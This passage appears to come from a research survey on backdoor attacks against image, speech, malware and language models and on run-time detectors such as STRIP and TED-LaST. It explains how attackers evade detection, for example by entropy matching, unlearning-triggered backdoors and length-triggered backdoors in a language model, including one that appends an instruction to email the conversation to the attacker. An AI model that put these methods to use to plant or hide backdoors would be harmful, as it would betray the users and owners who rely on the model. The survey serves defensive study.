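If no picture works, the attacker can make small calculated changes to one that contains the trigger. Riaz and Yu found that a weakened model gave the attacker's label after about two rounds of changes, compared with about 30 for clean pictures on a clean model. They also found that reducing the number of colours and blurring the image undid 80 per cent of ordinary attacks that use such changes, but only 0.05 per cent of the backdoor attacks.

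Cutting 30 rounds to two saves little time, because 30 rounds don't take long either. The comparison also changes both the model and the presence of the trigger, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the backdoor. Gao and colleagues pointed out that an attacker who can calculate changes for each input may not need a backdoor. The resistance to blurring is a better reason to use a backdoor than the saving in rounds.

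The entropy results also don't show how well STRIP catches the attacks that succeed. In a weakened model, the trigger fails on most pictures, and passing these as clean does no harm. Riaz and Yu don't report separate entropies for the few pictures on which the trigger works. Their perturbation results suggest that many of these would also get past STRIP, but not how many.

An attack with a low success rate would suit an attacker who can choose which photograph to upload to an identity check, but it would be less useful to one who needs every car to misread a particular stop sign.

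### Matching the clean entropies

Gao and colleagues' own adaptive attack made the model equally uncertain about clean and triggered inputs, but it raised the entropy of clean inputs to a suspicious level. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, by Robby Costales and colleagues, describes an attack designed to avoid that rise. The attacker first measures the model's normal entropies on blended images, then plants the backdoor using a training penalty for any change in their mean and spread.

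Costales and colleagues tested this on MNIST with a four-pixel trigger that made the model classify any digit as a 5. Before the attack, the model was 99.24 per cent accurate.

| Backdoor | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Entropy of triggered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.12% | 99.97% | Bunched near zero |
| With entropy matching | 97.36% | 95.16% | Almost the same as for clean inputs |

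This evades the check that Gao and colleagues proposed, because the attack doesn't change the entropies of clean inputs. Even a customer who had recorded those entropies when installing the model would see nothing unusual. A new threshold wouldn't help either. If clean and triggered inputs had identical entropy distributions, STRIP would flag both at the same rate, so at a false rejection rate of 1 per cent it would miss 99 per cent of triggered inputs.

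The published charts show nearly identical entropy distributions for clean and triggered inputs, but only for MNIST. Clean entropies were much higher on CIFAR-10 in Gao and colleagues' tests, so STRIP has more room to separate the two groups there. The attacker might lose more accuracy by raising triggered entropies to that level.

Entropy matching already lowers accuracy on MNIST. The model would misclassify 264 of 10,000 test digits, compared with 76 before the attack. A customer who had measured accuracy earlier and repeated the test would probably see the difference.

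Costales and colleagues assume an attacker who has broken into the customer's computer, knows the model's parameters and can overwrite them in memory while the model is running. This gets around any inspection the customer made before installing the model. However, an attacker with that much control might just turn STRIP off. Costales and colleagues argue that altering parameters is still attractive because investigators would find it much harder to work out the purpose of altered parameters than of malicious code.

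Regularly comparing the parameters in memory with a trusted copy could expose the change, if the attacker couldn't interfere with the comparison. But it wouldn't help against a dishonest supplier, who could match the entropies during training and deliver the model already backdoored. The customer would then have no earlier accuracy or entropy measurements for comparison. The 2020 review *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* concludes that STRIP and several other defences are not hard to bypass if an attacker trains the model to evade them.

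### Models that are uncertain about clean inputs

STRIP can also fail without any attempt to evade it. *Like Oil and Water* (Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies training methods for group robustness, which aim to make a model accurate on groups with few training examples. One of its datasets, Waterbirds, contains 4,795 training pictures of land birds and water birds. Most show the bird on a matching background, so an ordinary model tends to misclassify the few water birds on land backgrounds.

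Just Train Twice trains one model, finds the pictures it gets wrong and gives them much more weight when training a second. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues found that this also gives more weight to poison. When mislabelled pictures containing the trigger made up 1 per cent of the training set, the method selected 98.5 per cent of them for extra weight. The backdoor then worked 20.4 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 per cent when the researchers kept the poison out of the reweighting.

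They then ran STRIP on a model trained for group robustness. No entropy threshold could catch the triggered pictures without also flagging clean ones. Group-robustness training uses strong regularisation to stop a model fitting its training data too closely. They suspect this kept the model from making very confident predictions, which would make entropy high for every kind of input.

A weak backdoor could be another reason. The STRIP test seems to have used the Waterbirds model whose trigger worked only about a fifth of the time. Most triggered pictures would then behave like clean ones even in a more confident model, as in Riaz and Yu's experiments. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to test a strong backdoor in a heavily regularised model.

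Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues had little success filtering out the poison before the second round of training. They used EPIC, which drops training examples with isolated gradients. Getting the attack's success rate below 1 per cent reduced accuracy by more than 35 percentage points on the group with the lowest accuracy, because EPIC also removed many of that group's pictures.

### Attacks that need only data

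With TaCT, an attacker can defeat STRIP without controlling training. Qi and colleagues designed two more attacks of this kind in *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022). Adaptive-Blend spreads a faint pattern over the image, and Adaptive-Patch uses four different patches. Both attacks keep the correct labels on some of the training images that contain the trigger, so that the network doesn't learn to rely on the trigger alone.

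Adaptive-Blend was designed against a different family of defences, which look for poisoned pictures as a separate cluster in the network's internal representation. Its effect on STRIP is harder to predict. The correctly labelled examples should make the network less certain when another picture interferes with the trigger. But Adaptive-Blend also trains the network on parts of the pattern, which might help it recognise a trigger that blending has partly hidden.

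A more recent data-only attack stays inactive until the model's owner deletes some training data. Machine unlearning removes the influence of particular examples from a trained model, for instance when people ask a company to delete their data. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design*, describe an attacker who contributes two kinds of correctly labelled pictures. One kind teaches the model to respond to a trigger, and the other suppresses that response. The attacker later asks the owner to delete some of the suppressing pictures, and unlearning them activates the attack.

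On CIFAR-10, deleting 250 pictures raised the trigger's success rate from 12.67 to 87.87 per cent and reduced clean accuracy from 93.35 to 83.24 per cent. An owner might not find this drop in accuracy suspicious, because deleting random clean pictures from a clean model by the same method lowered accuracy by more than seven percentage points. With a slower deletion method, which retrains the affected part of the system, the attack succeeded 89.01 per cent of the time and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

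Zhao and colleagues tested STRIP with the faster deletion method. Before deletion, the entropies of clean and triggered images overlapped substantially, as expected with the backdoor mostly inactive. They still overlapped on CIFAR-10 after the backdoor became active. On ImageNet-10, a set of ten ImageNet classes, triggered images moved towards higher entropy, away from the range that STRIP flags. The attack makes a separate trigger for each image, as in Nguyen and Tran's input-aware attack, which probably explains why blending disrupts the trigger. Evading STRIP was a secondary benefit of the attack, whose main purpose was to keep the backdoor inactive during early inspections.

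The attacker must first train substitute models that imitate both the victim's training and its deletion method, and the owner must carry out the deletion request. The attack still worked when the substitute used a different network design or deletion method from the victim's, though usually less well.

An attacker who trains the model has more freedom. *On Model Outsourcing Adaptive Attacks to Deep Learning Backdoor Defenses* (2024) reports a single approach that evaded five leading defences, including Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct the trigger from a finished model. With a small white square as the trigger, the attack succeeded more than 97 per cent of the time. STRIP wasn't among the five defences, so the result isn't direct evidence about blending, but it weakens the general argument that attackers must accept a lower success rate to avoid detection. The method makes the model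 respond more specifically to the exact trigger, which might also make the trigger less likely to work after blending.

The table shows what each attacker needs to control and whether STRIP was an intended target.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | Was STRIP a target? |
|---|---|---|
| TaCT | Part of the training data | Yes, among several defences |
| Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch | Part of the training data | No |
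| Backdoor activated by unlearning | Part of the training data, and deletion requests for it | No |
| Input-aware triggers | Training, and each attacked image | Yes, among several defences |
| WaNet | Training | Not primarily |
| Low-success-rate backdoor | Training, with a copy of the model kept for testing | Yes, among several defences |
| Outsourcing attack | Training | Not among the five named defences |
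| Architectural backdoor | The network's structure | No |
| Entropy matching | The model's parameters in memory | Yes, specifically |

### Replies from defenders

STRIP might do better against the unlearning attack on ImageNet-10 if it flagged unusually high entropies as well as low ones, as BackdoorBench's version already does. It could then catch triggered images whose entropy rises far enough above the clean range. This wouldn't help on CIFAR-10, where the entropies of clean and triggered images overlap, or against entropy matching.

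Tang and colleagues proposed SCAn as a defence against their own attack. It examines the network's internal representations instead of its predictions. It splits each representation into a part that identifies the object, such as a person's face, and a part for variation, such as pose or lighting. SCAn estimates the normal variation from all classes together, then tests whether any one class looks like a mixture of two groups. Triggered pictures from another class would form the second group, even if they are hard to tell apart from genuine members individually.

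SCAn requires more access than STRIP. The defender needs the network's internal representations, the data it has classified and a set of clean data. Tang and colleagues varied the size of the clean set from 10 down to 1 per cent of the size of the training set. SCAn also assumes that objects in different classes vary in much the same way, which is reasonable for faces or traffic signs but less so for a dataset that includes both frogs and trucks.

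Developers who train their own models can instead use the method in *Mellivora Capensis* (2024), which trains a clean model on poisoned data without a trusted clean set. In tests on four datasets, the method performed consistently well against TaCT, Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch. A version of SCAn and one other defence also worked well against all three attacks, but noticeably reduced the model's accuracy.

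A customer who has only the finished model can't retrain it this way, because the method needs the original training data. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) points out that distributed training and privacy protection are leaving more defenders with access to a model but not to its training data.

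## Other run-time tests, and their use on text, speech and language models

STRIP blends other pictures into an input and checks whether the prediction changes. Some later detectors run the same check but change the pixel values or the model's parameters instead. Others examine the network's internals without disturbing the input. Researchers have also tried STRIP on models for text and speech, and on models that produce more than one label, but it has worked less well on these.

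### Brightening, rescaling and corrupting

SCALE-UP, by Junfeng Guo and colleagues (2023), multiplies all of an image's pixel values by several factors and cuts off anything above the maximum brightness. It then calculates how often the label stays the same:

consistency(x) = (number of factors s for which f(clip(s·x)) and f(x) give the same label) / (number of factors)

If the label stays the same at four of five brightness factors, the consistency is 0.8. Clean images tend to change label as they get brighter, while images with the trigger tend to keep the attacker's label, so the program flags images with high consistency. The defender needs only the predicted labels, which even a remote service provides.

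The limit on brightness can interfere with the test. Multiplying a pixel at 0.2 by 5 brings it to the maximum of 1, so a dark grey background turns white and hides a white trigger. MNIST digits are almost entirely black and white, so multiplication hardly changes them, and clean digits would probably keep their labels too.

IBD-PSC, which Linshan Hou and colleagues published in 2024, avoids this limit by enlarging the parameters of the model's later batch-normalisation layers instead of scaling the image. It then checks whether the model remains confident in its original label. Confidence usually falls for clean images and stays high for triggered ones. The defender needs access to the parameters, a network with batch-normalisation layers and a small set of clean images.

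An attacker could respond to SCALE-UP by training the model to classify brightened triggered images correctly. To evade IBD-PSC, an attacker could make predictions on clean inputs as stable as those on triggered inputs when the model's parameters are scaled up. Both papers report that their detectors resisted adaptive attacks in tests.

TeCo, by Xiaogeng Liu and colleagues (2023), applies many kinds of corruption to an image, such as blur, noise and changes of contrast. It increases the severity of each kind and records the level at which the predicted label first changes. A clean image's label might change at levels 3, 3, 2 and 3 for four kinds of corruption. A triggered image's label might change only at level 5 for three of them but at level 1 for blur, because blur destroys the trigger. The standard deviation of these levels is 0.43 for the clean image and 1.73 for the triggered one,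 and TeCo flags images with a large standard deviation. It needs only the model's predicted labels. Independent tests have been much less favourable than this example.

### Following an input through the network

TED, short for topological evolution dynamics, compares an input with clean images at every layer of the network. Mo, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *TED-LaST*, describe how it works and how to repair it against adaptive attacks. At each layer, the program ranks the clean images by how similar their internal representations are to the input's. It then notes the rank K of the closest image from the class that the model predicts:

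TED(x) = [K₁(x), K₂(x), …, K_N(x)]

Suppose a trigger makes the model classify a cat as a truck. In the early layers the cat still resembles other animals, so the nearest truck may rank only 40th among the images closest to it. From the early layers to the late ones, the nearest truck's rank might go 40, 25, 6, 1, while for a real truck it might go 3, 2, 1, 1. A detector trained on the ranks of clean images would flag the cat as an outlier. The defender needs the network's internal activations and some labelled clean images, 200 per class in these tests.

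Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch make this harder because they stop the network from relying too heavily on the trigger, partly by using a weaker trigger in training than in the attack. Triggered images then pass through the layers more like ordinary images. Mo and colleagues identify two weaknesses in TED. It uses one detector for all classes, so an image wrongly classified as a truck can pass if its ranks would be normal for a ship. It also gives every layer equal weight, so it can miss a small difference in a few informative layers.

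TED-LaST trains a separate detector for each predicted class and multiplies each rank by a weight for its layer. To find the weights, the program links every clean image to its nearest neighbours and measures how far the links stay within the class, or within the rest of the images, more often than chance would produce. This measure, Q, is called modularity. The weight is

w = (Q − Q_min) / (Q_max − Q_min)

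where the minimum and maximum are taken over all layers. The layer that separates the class best gets a weight of 1, and the worst gets 0.

The table shows the share of triggered CIFAR-10 images that each method caught, calculated from the precision and F1 scores in *TED-LaST*. The methods wrongly flagged roughly 3 to 8 per cent of clean images.

| Attack | STRIP | TeCo | TED | TED-LaST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
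| Ordinary square patch | 99% | 18% | 91% | 99% |
| Adap-Blend | 4% | 50% | 57% | 93% |
| Adap-Patch | 1% | 1% | 70% | 91% |
| Combined attack with several target classes | 7% | 1% | 67% | 85% |

STRIP did no better than chance against Adap-Blend and worse than chance against Adap-Patch, since flagging 5 per cent of images at random would catch 5 per cent of the triggered ones. TeCo missed most triggered images even with the ordinary patch, so adaptive attacks can't be its only problem.

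In the combined attack, the class that the same trigger produces depends on the input's original class and the trigger's strength. The attack succeeded 84.1 per cent of the time, but the model's clean accuracy was 78.8 per cent, compared with 86.4 per cent for the model with the ordinary patch. The attack combines existing poisoning tricks and doesn't target TED-LaST's ranks directly. An attacker who controls training could add a penalty for unusual ranks, much as Costales and colleagues did with STRIP's entropies.

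STRIP's results in these tests also varied in ways that are hard to explain. It caught 5 per cent of images with a source-specific trigger, but 95 per cent when the attacker also added correctly labelled triggered images, which should have made detection harder. On traffic signs, it caught only 1 per cent with the same combination. We should therefore be careful about drawing conclusions from any one figure.

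False alarms are a problem for TED-LaST too. If one input in 10,000 carries a trigger, and a detector catches 93 per cent of triggered inputs but wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean ones, fewer than one in 500 of its alarms will be genuine.

### Replacing, deleting and adding words

Sentences can't be averaged the way pictures can, so STRIP-ViTA, Gao and colleagues' follow-up to STRIP for vision, text and audio, replaces some of the input's words with words from clean texts. Replacing a film review's most telling words may change the model's label from positive to negative, but if a trigger word remains, the model should keep giving the attacker's label.

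But replacing words can also remove the trigger. If the program replaces a third of the words at random, a one-word trigger survives in about two-thirds of the copies, while a trigger made of three separate words survives intact in only about 30 per cent. Replacing fewer words would preserve more triggers but disturb clean texts less.

ONION, by Fanchao Qi and colleagues, tries to delete the trigger before the model reads the text. It uses a language model to measure the text's perplexity, which is how unexpected the text is, and repeats the measurement with each word removed in turn. If removing a word makes the text much more natural, ONION deletes that word. This works for a trigger such as the meaningless string "cf", but a trigger that is a natural phrase or an unusual sentence structure adds few words that stand out in this way.

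RAP, by Wenkai Yang and colleagues, tests a text by adding a rare word to it. The defender first adjusts the model's internal representation of that word until adding it to clean texts lowers the probability of a chosen class, such as "not spam" in a spam filter, by a set amount. A trigger in the text makes the probability fall less, so RAP flags texts on which the added word has little effect. The test needs only one extra query per text, but the defender must be able to change the word's representation and must know which class to protect.

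### From spoken commands to whole transcripts

Recordings are easier to combine than sentences, because a program can add two sound waves together. In *SpeechGuard*, first presented at a conference in 2024, Xin and Lv (2026) adapted STRIP to models that recognise spoken commands. They point out that adding the same sound to a quiet recording and a loud one disturbs them by different amounts. Their version, S-STRIP, adjusts the volume of the added sound p to suit each recording x:

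x + αp, where α = √(Σx² / (10^(q/10) · Σp²))

q is the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels. They set it to 10, which gives the recording ten times as much energy as the added sound. The rest of the test works as in STRIP.

They tried three triggers (random noise, environmental noise and a high-pitched pulse) on two tasks with ten possible words each. At a false rejection rate of 1 per cent, S-STRIP missed at most 1.5 per cent of triggered recordings on a convolutional network and between 2.9 and 16.1 per cent on a recurrent network. Raising the false rejection rate to 5 per cent still left up to 10 per cent undetected. They don't report results for the original STRIP, so we can't tell how much the volume adjustment helped. All the triggers worked on any recording, and the attacker made no attempt to evade the test.

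SpeechGuard also tries to repair flagged recordings, so that a false alarm need not block a user's command. A second network masks the parts of the sound that seem to belong to the trigger. Masking reduced the attack's success rate to below 10 per cent, and the model then correctly recognised 61 to 95 per cent of the triggered recordings. Masking clean recordings lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 36 percentage points, with the largest losses when the trigger was random noise.

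An attacker may want to change only one word of a transcription system's output. In *GhostWord*, Nafez, Kiani Feriz and colleagues (2026) laid a burst of noise about 400 milliseconds long over a spoken word. The poisoned model then wrote the attacker's word in its place, for instance "allowed" instead of "denied", and transcribed the rest normally. The attack succeeded 89.3 per cent of the time on average.

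Nafez and colleagues tested a word-level version of STRIP, because disturbing the whole recording would change many words at once and hide the one that stays stable. They located each word in the audio and made 1,000 copies of the recording with random noise added only to that word. Transcripts can differ in length, so the fifth word in one may correspond to the sixth in another. The researchers therefore matched each new transcript to the original before calculating the entropy of the words that appeared in that position.

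The average entropy was 0.92 for triggered words and 0.99 for other words, too small a difference to be useful for detection. The difference was this small even though the test directly counts changes in the predicted word, which STRIP's original formula doesn't do.

The test covered only 30 triggered recordings of about ten words each, and Nafez and colleagues report only the averages. An entropy near 1 is low for clean words. If they measured it in bits, two equally common answers would give 1, while 1,000 different answers would give almost 10. The noise may therefore have been too weak to disturb the clean words. Stronger noise might reveal a difference, but it might also drown out the trigger, which is itself noise.

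### A trigger with no words

Generated text is harder still to test. A classifier produces one set of probabilities over a fixed list of classes, while a language model produces a new set for every token, over a vocabulary of many thousands, and each set depends on the tokens before it. Entropy can be high because the model could phrase the same answer in several ways, or low because many answers begin with the same stock phrase. Adding a second text to the prompt may also change the question.

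Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026), in *MetaBackdoor*, simplified the problem by measuring the entropy of only the first token of the answer. This suits their test, in which the model gives a very short answer assigning a news article to a topic, but it wouldn't suit a backdoor that acts later in the answer. In another of their attacks, the model replies normally and then adds an instruction to email the conversation to the attacker, so the first token would look ordinary.

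Their trigger is input length. They trained Gemma-3-4B, a language model with about four billion parameters, to give the attacker's topic whenever the input had at least 90 tokens. The model can learn this because it encodes each token's position. In their tests of how many poisoned examples such a backdoor needs, 90 gave an average success rate of 91.43 per cent.

STRIP made 15 copies of each input and added different clean text to each copy, making it about 60 tokens longer. The table shows the average entropy for inputs that were too short to activate the backdoor by themselves.

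| Original length in tokens | Approximate length with added text | Entropy, backdoored model | Entropy, clean model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25–34 | 85–94 | 1.04 | 0.98 |
| 35–44 | 95–104 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| 45–54 | 105–114 | 0.42 | 0.87 |
| 55–64 | 115–124 | 0.12 | 0.84 |
| 65–70 | 125–130 | 0.01 | 0.79 |

Wen and colleagues conclude that STRIP detects the backdoor only when the added text pushes the input past the trigger length. The shortest inputs end up close to 90 tokens and show no useful difference in entropy. But this doesn't fully explain the results. Inputs of 35 to 44 tokens should have reached about 95 to 104, yet their entropy was only 0.16 lower than in the clean model. The difference grew gradually, perhaps partly because the added texts varied in length.

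Even the strongest result doesn't identify a triggered input. A 70-token article is clean by the attacker's rule, but STRIP lengthens it enough to activate the backdoor. Its entropy would then be about as low as a triggered 100-token article's. This low entropy could reveal that the model has a backdoor, but a customer would need a clean model or some other standard for comparison. Wen and colleagues also expect STRIP to do worse if the backdoor responds only to an exact length or a narrow range, because the added text could push a triggered input out of that range.

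ONION had no trigger word to delete. At its most aggressive setting, it shortened the articles from 100 to 89.9 tokens on average, which pushed some below the length threshold and reduced the attack's success rate only from 100 to 90.5 per cent. A defender who suspects a length trigger could instead test versions of the same text at different lengths and look for a sudden change in the model's answers.

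### Labelled pixels and program files

In semantic segmentation, a model assigns a class to every pixel, for example to show a self-driving car where the road is. A backdoor can change a small part of this output and leave the rest correct. *Poisoning the Pixels* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes one attack that makes the model label a car as road, with a success rate of 94.28 per cent.

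To apply STRIP, entropy was calculated for each pixel and the results were combined into one score per image. The area under the curve (AUC) measured how well this score separated clean and triggered images, with 1 meaning perfect separation and 0.5 no better than guessing. Across nine attacks, the AUC was between 0.43 and 0.52, and STRIP never caught more than 11 per cent of triggered images.

Zhang and colleagues explain that these attacks change labels locally and leave a signal too weak to detect across the whole image. Suppose a trigger lowers the entropy by 0.5 across a car that covers 2 per cent of the picture. The picture's average entropy then falls by only 0.01, which ordinary differences between street scenes would hide. A defender could score each region separately, but checking many more scores would create more chances of a false alarm.

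TeCo did only slightly better, with an AUC between 0.48 and 0.61. At its most sensitive setting, it caught 12 to 38 per cent of triggered images. This was a loose adaptation of TeCo, because it measured how much each segmentation changed under 15 corruptions, whereas the original test compares the effects of different corruptions with one another.

Malware detectors do produce a single label, but program files are hard to disturb without breaking them. *RAMP* (Xin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attacks detectors that classify files as harmless or malicious from their raw bytes. The attacker modifies harmless programs until the detector almost takes them for malware, then adds a trigger. The label "harmless" is still correct, but the detector has to rely on the trigger to reach it. Later, the same trigger makes real malware pass as harmless.

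Xin and colleagues' version of STRIP made 20 variants of each file by adding content from harmless programs to its unused space. At a false rejection rate of 5 per cent, it detected none of the triggered files. They conclude that the triggered files don't have the consistently low entropy that STRIP requires.

Adding bytes may also be an unsuitable way to disturb a file. It leaves both the trigger and the program's original content in place, so it may not make the detector any less certain about a clean file. With only two classes, entropy can't exceed 1, and these detectors were more than 98 per cent accurate on clean files, so there was probably little room for entropy to differ between clean and triggered files. One of the two detectors also had a weak backdoor, which succeeded only 21.93 per cent of the time in the tests of other defences.

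### What transfers from images

Disturbing an input and watching for an unusually stable prediction can also work on other kinds of data, if the disturbance changes the model's predictions on clean inputs without destroying the trigger. Adding sounds together does this fairly well for short spoken commands. Before using the test, a defender can check how much the disturbance changes predictions on clean inputs. If they hardly change, a stable prediction can't indicate a trigger. Checking whether the trigger survives is harder, because the defender doesn't know what it is.

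STRIP's entropy score is better suited to classifiers that give each input one label from a fixed list than to models whose outputs have many parts. When the output is a transcript, a segmented image or a chatbot's answer, the defender has to decide which part to measure, and the attacker can change a different part.

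## How defences are tested, and what theory rules out

Clipping, mixup and STRIP all did well in their first tests, and each did worse against an attacker who had prepared for it. Suppose A is the set of attacks that an attacker could carry out, and s(a, d) is the success rate of attack a against defence d. A defender needs to know

max over a in A of s(a, d)

but an experiment measures s(a, d) for only a few attacks. Its highest figure is therefore only a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve.

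### What an adaptive test needs

In a sound adaptive test, the attacker knows how the defence works and optimises the attack against it. The researchers also run the unadapted attack, to find out how much the defence relies on the attacker not knowing about it. Gradient matching, for example, was far more successful against four-way mixup when it was adapted to that defence. The comparison can also reveal that an adaptive attack is weak, as with the one against CutMix that did worse than the original poison.

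Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) gave an early example of such a test in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. They attacked five filters that remove suspicious examples before training, such as those far from their class average, far from their nearest neighbours or with a high training loss. The attacker aimed to raise a linear classifier's overall error and could add poisoned examples equal to 3 per cent of the clean data. Each filter removed the most suspicious 5 per cent of each class. The attacker knew the clean training data, the test data and the defender's training method.

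An attacker can fool some of these filters by placing the poisoned examples close together, so that each has near neighbours. Koh and colleagues proved that this does not weaken the attack against two common types of linear classifier, provided that the examples that pass the filter form a fixed convex set in each class. Copies of just two poisoned examples, one per class, can then achieve any result that many different ones can. This is consistent with Hong and colleagues' finding that an earlier attack by Koh and colleagues used three distinct images. Adding a little random noise to each copy would get the poison past a filter for duplicates.

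The loss filter is harder to plan for because it depends on the model that the poison produces. Koh and colleagues therefore began by choosing decoy parameters, which describe a model with a high test error that the poison might plausibly lead to. They then required every poisoned example to satisfy

L(f(x; θ_decoy), y) ≤ τ

where τ is a fixed limit. If the attack works, the trained model resembles the decoy, and the poisoned examples have a low loss.

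On the Enron collection of emails, a spam filter trained on 4,137 clean messages had an error rate of 2.9 per cent. Adding about 124 poisoned messages raised it to 23.7 per cent. When the attack did not use the decoy constraint, the loss filter held the error to 10.0 per cent, so a researcher who had tested only that version of the attack would have thought the loss filter much more effective.

The attacks' success also depended on the dataset. Another of the attacks raised the error above 20 per cent on Enron and from 1 to 8 per cent on pictures of dogs and fish, but had no appreciable effect on MNIST images of 1s and 7s. The time an attack took depended heavily on how the attacker computed it. One attack needed 27 seconds to reach an error of 17 per cent on Enron, while another needed 286 minutes.

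Assuming the attacker has full knowledge can overstate the danger. When the defender used a different loss function or made only one pass over the data, the loss filter prevented much of the damage, although the other four filters still failed. Koh and colleagues nevertheless argue that defenders should plan for an attacker with full knowledge.

### What researchers usually test

Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that about 58 per cent considered an adaptive attacker. The share was roughly 67 per cent at security conferences and 55 per cent at AI conferences. These figures are hard to reconcile with their claim, in the introduction, that researchers "almost never" test against attackers who know the defence. But a paper can count as considering an adaptive attacker even if the attack is weak, and they warn that such a test doesn't prove a defence effective.

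Over 73 per cent of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10. In their conclusion, Abad and colleagues make the stronger claim that these papers used only those datasets. About 20 per cent of the defences were tested on ImageNet-1K, the 1,000-class version of ImageNet. Only about 5 per cent of the papers reported the defence's running time. The newest of the five most commonly used attacks dates from 2021. They also list Du and colleagues' work on clipping among a few papers that didn't compare their method with any other defence.

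### Running defences side by side

Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own. They used MNIST, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet-1K, with four network designs and five attacks, including Narcissus and WaNet. They poisoned between 0.5 and 20 per cent of the training images and also tested each defence on models without a backdoor. The successful runs took more than 170 days of computing time.

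The paper gives the number of defences as 16 in its abstract and 15 elsewhere. Its list has 16 names on 15 rows because I-BAU and BAN share a row.

The table shows results for five of these defences with 1 per cent of the training images poisoned, averaged over attacks and network designs. Metasift tries to pick out a clean part of the training data, NAD and I-BAU repair a finished model, and BadExpert and SCALE-UP inspect inputs at run time.

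| Defence | Attack success, CIFAR-100 | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-100 | Attack success, ImageNet-1K | Clean accuracy, ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metasift | 22.7% | 12.3% | 0.2% | 70.8% |
| NAD | 33.2% | 64.5% | 50.0% | 0.1% |
| I-BAU | 24.6% | 40.2% | 0.9% | 2.1% |
| BadExpert | 73.9% | 82.1% | 57.3% | 76.8% |
| SCALE-UP | 62.4% | 63.2% | 84.7% | 19.6% |

Metasift was the only defence that protected models on ImageNet-1K while preserving their accuracy. That result covers only three of the five attacks, because the other two, Narcissus and AdvDoor, hardly worked on that dataset even without a defence. On CIFAR-100, Metasift left models almost useless. I-BAU also stopped nearly every attack on ImageNet-1K, but it destroyed the model's accuracy. NAD reduced accuracy on ImageNet-1K to 0.1 per cent, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes.

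SCALE-UP did badly on both larger datasets. On ImageNet-1K, even models without a backdoor had a clean accuracy of only about 20 per cent with SCALE-UP, compared with an average of about 69 per cent for the same four network designs undefended. SCALE-UP probably flagged many clean images as triggered.

SCALE-UP's attack success rates are harder to interpret. On ImageNet-1K they ranged from 78.9 to 99.7 per cent, while the three working attacks averaged about 74 per cent without a defence. A filter can't make a backdoor work on more images, so Abad and colleagues may have counted only the triggered images that SCALE-UP let through. In that case, we can't tell from the figures how many it caught. Failed runs missing from the averages could also explain part of the difference.

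Abad and colleagues used every defence with its default settings and acknowledge that this probably underestimated how well several of them work. Metasift's results vary widely between datasets, possibly because of its settings. When they repeated one experiment ten times, the attack success rate fluctuated widely for more than half of the defences, so a single run can be misleading. They also used the same five attacks on every defence instead of designing one for each, so they did not follow their own recommendation to test against adaptive attackers.

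They did not run STRIP, DP-SGD or mixup, although STRIP was the second most common defence used for comparison in the papers they reviewed. Pang and colleagues included STRIP among the 15 defences in TrojanZoo, alongside 12 attacks, two of which are designed to evade defences. They found that attacks with higher success rates were more likely to be caught by filters such as STRIP, which agrees with Riaz and Yu's later results on weakened backdoors. They also concluded that most defences fail against adaptive attacks. Their 15 defences don't include DP-SGD or mixup either, so direct comparisons between the gradient, augmentation and run-time approaches remain rare.

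Attacks can also seem more effective than they are. In *Just How Toxic Is Data Poisoning?*, Avi Schwarzschild and colleagues compared poisoning attacks under common conditions and found that many failed in more realistic settings. A defence that stops such an attack in its original set-up may therefore have stopped an attack that posed little threat in practice.

### Using defences together

Pang and colleagues report that combining complementary defences, such as inspecting the model and filtering its inputs, gives much more robust protection. This makes sense if an attack that evades one defence becomes easier for the other to detect.

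Adding more defences of the same kind may achieve much less. Koh and colleagues ran five filters one at a time, but they designed their poison to pass all five, so using the filters together would probably not have stopped it.

Another reason Abbasi and colleagues recommend layered defences is that attackers can enter at different points. Some edit a released model or change a single bit in the computer's memory, so defenders also need to check where the model came from and whether anyone has altered it.

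Defences can also interfere with one another. If clipping or mixup weakens a backdoor without removing it, STRIP has a weaker signal to detect. False alarms also add up, so two run-time tests that each flag 1 per cent of clean inputs will together flag up to 2 per cent if the program rejects anything either test flags. Researchers therefore have to test the combination itself, against an attacker who knows about all its parts.

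### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better testing can't solve the whole problem, because some backdoors are provably undetectable under standard assumptions in cryptography. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a customer who pays an untrustworthy company to train a classifier. Let f be an honest model and f̂ a version with a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test T satisfies

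|Pr[T(f) = 1] − Pr[T(f̂) = 1]| ≤ negl(n)

Here T outputs 1 when it classifies the model as backdoored, and n is the length of the attacker's secret key. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of n. The term negl(n) shrinks faster than 1 divided by any power of n, so with a long enough key an efficient test does practically no better than guessing.

The first result applies to any classifier, provided the customer can only query the model. It uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The backdoored model checks whether part of the input is a valid signature for the rest. If it is, the model outputs the attacker's answer, and otherwise it behaves exactly like the model without the backdoor. To find an input on which the two models differ, the customer would have to forge a signature. Even someone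 who has seen inputs that trigger the backdoor can't produce new ones.

STRIP would probably fail against such a backdoor. Blending a triggered image with another picture changes the signed content, so the signature no longer matches and the model treats the blend as clean. For the same reason, a defender might be able to disable the trigger by slightly altering every input before classification. This result also doesn't rule out that a customer who can read the model's parameters might notice the signature check.

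The second result holds even if the customer can examine the architecture, the parameters and the training data. It applies to learning over random features, in which a program draws a layer of random numbers, leaves it fixed and trains only what comes after it. The attacker follows the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. No efficient test can distinguish the tampered numbers from ordinary ones, but they contain a hidden pattern that lets the attacker change the model's answers. The proof assumes that continuous learning with errors, a mathematical problem, has no efficient solution.

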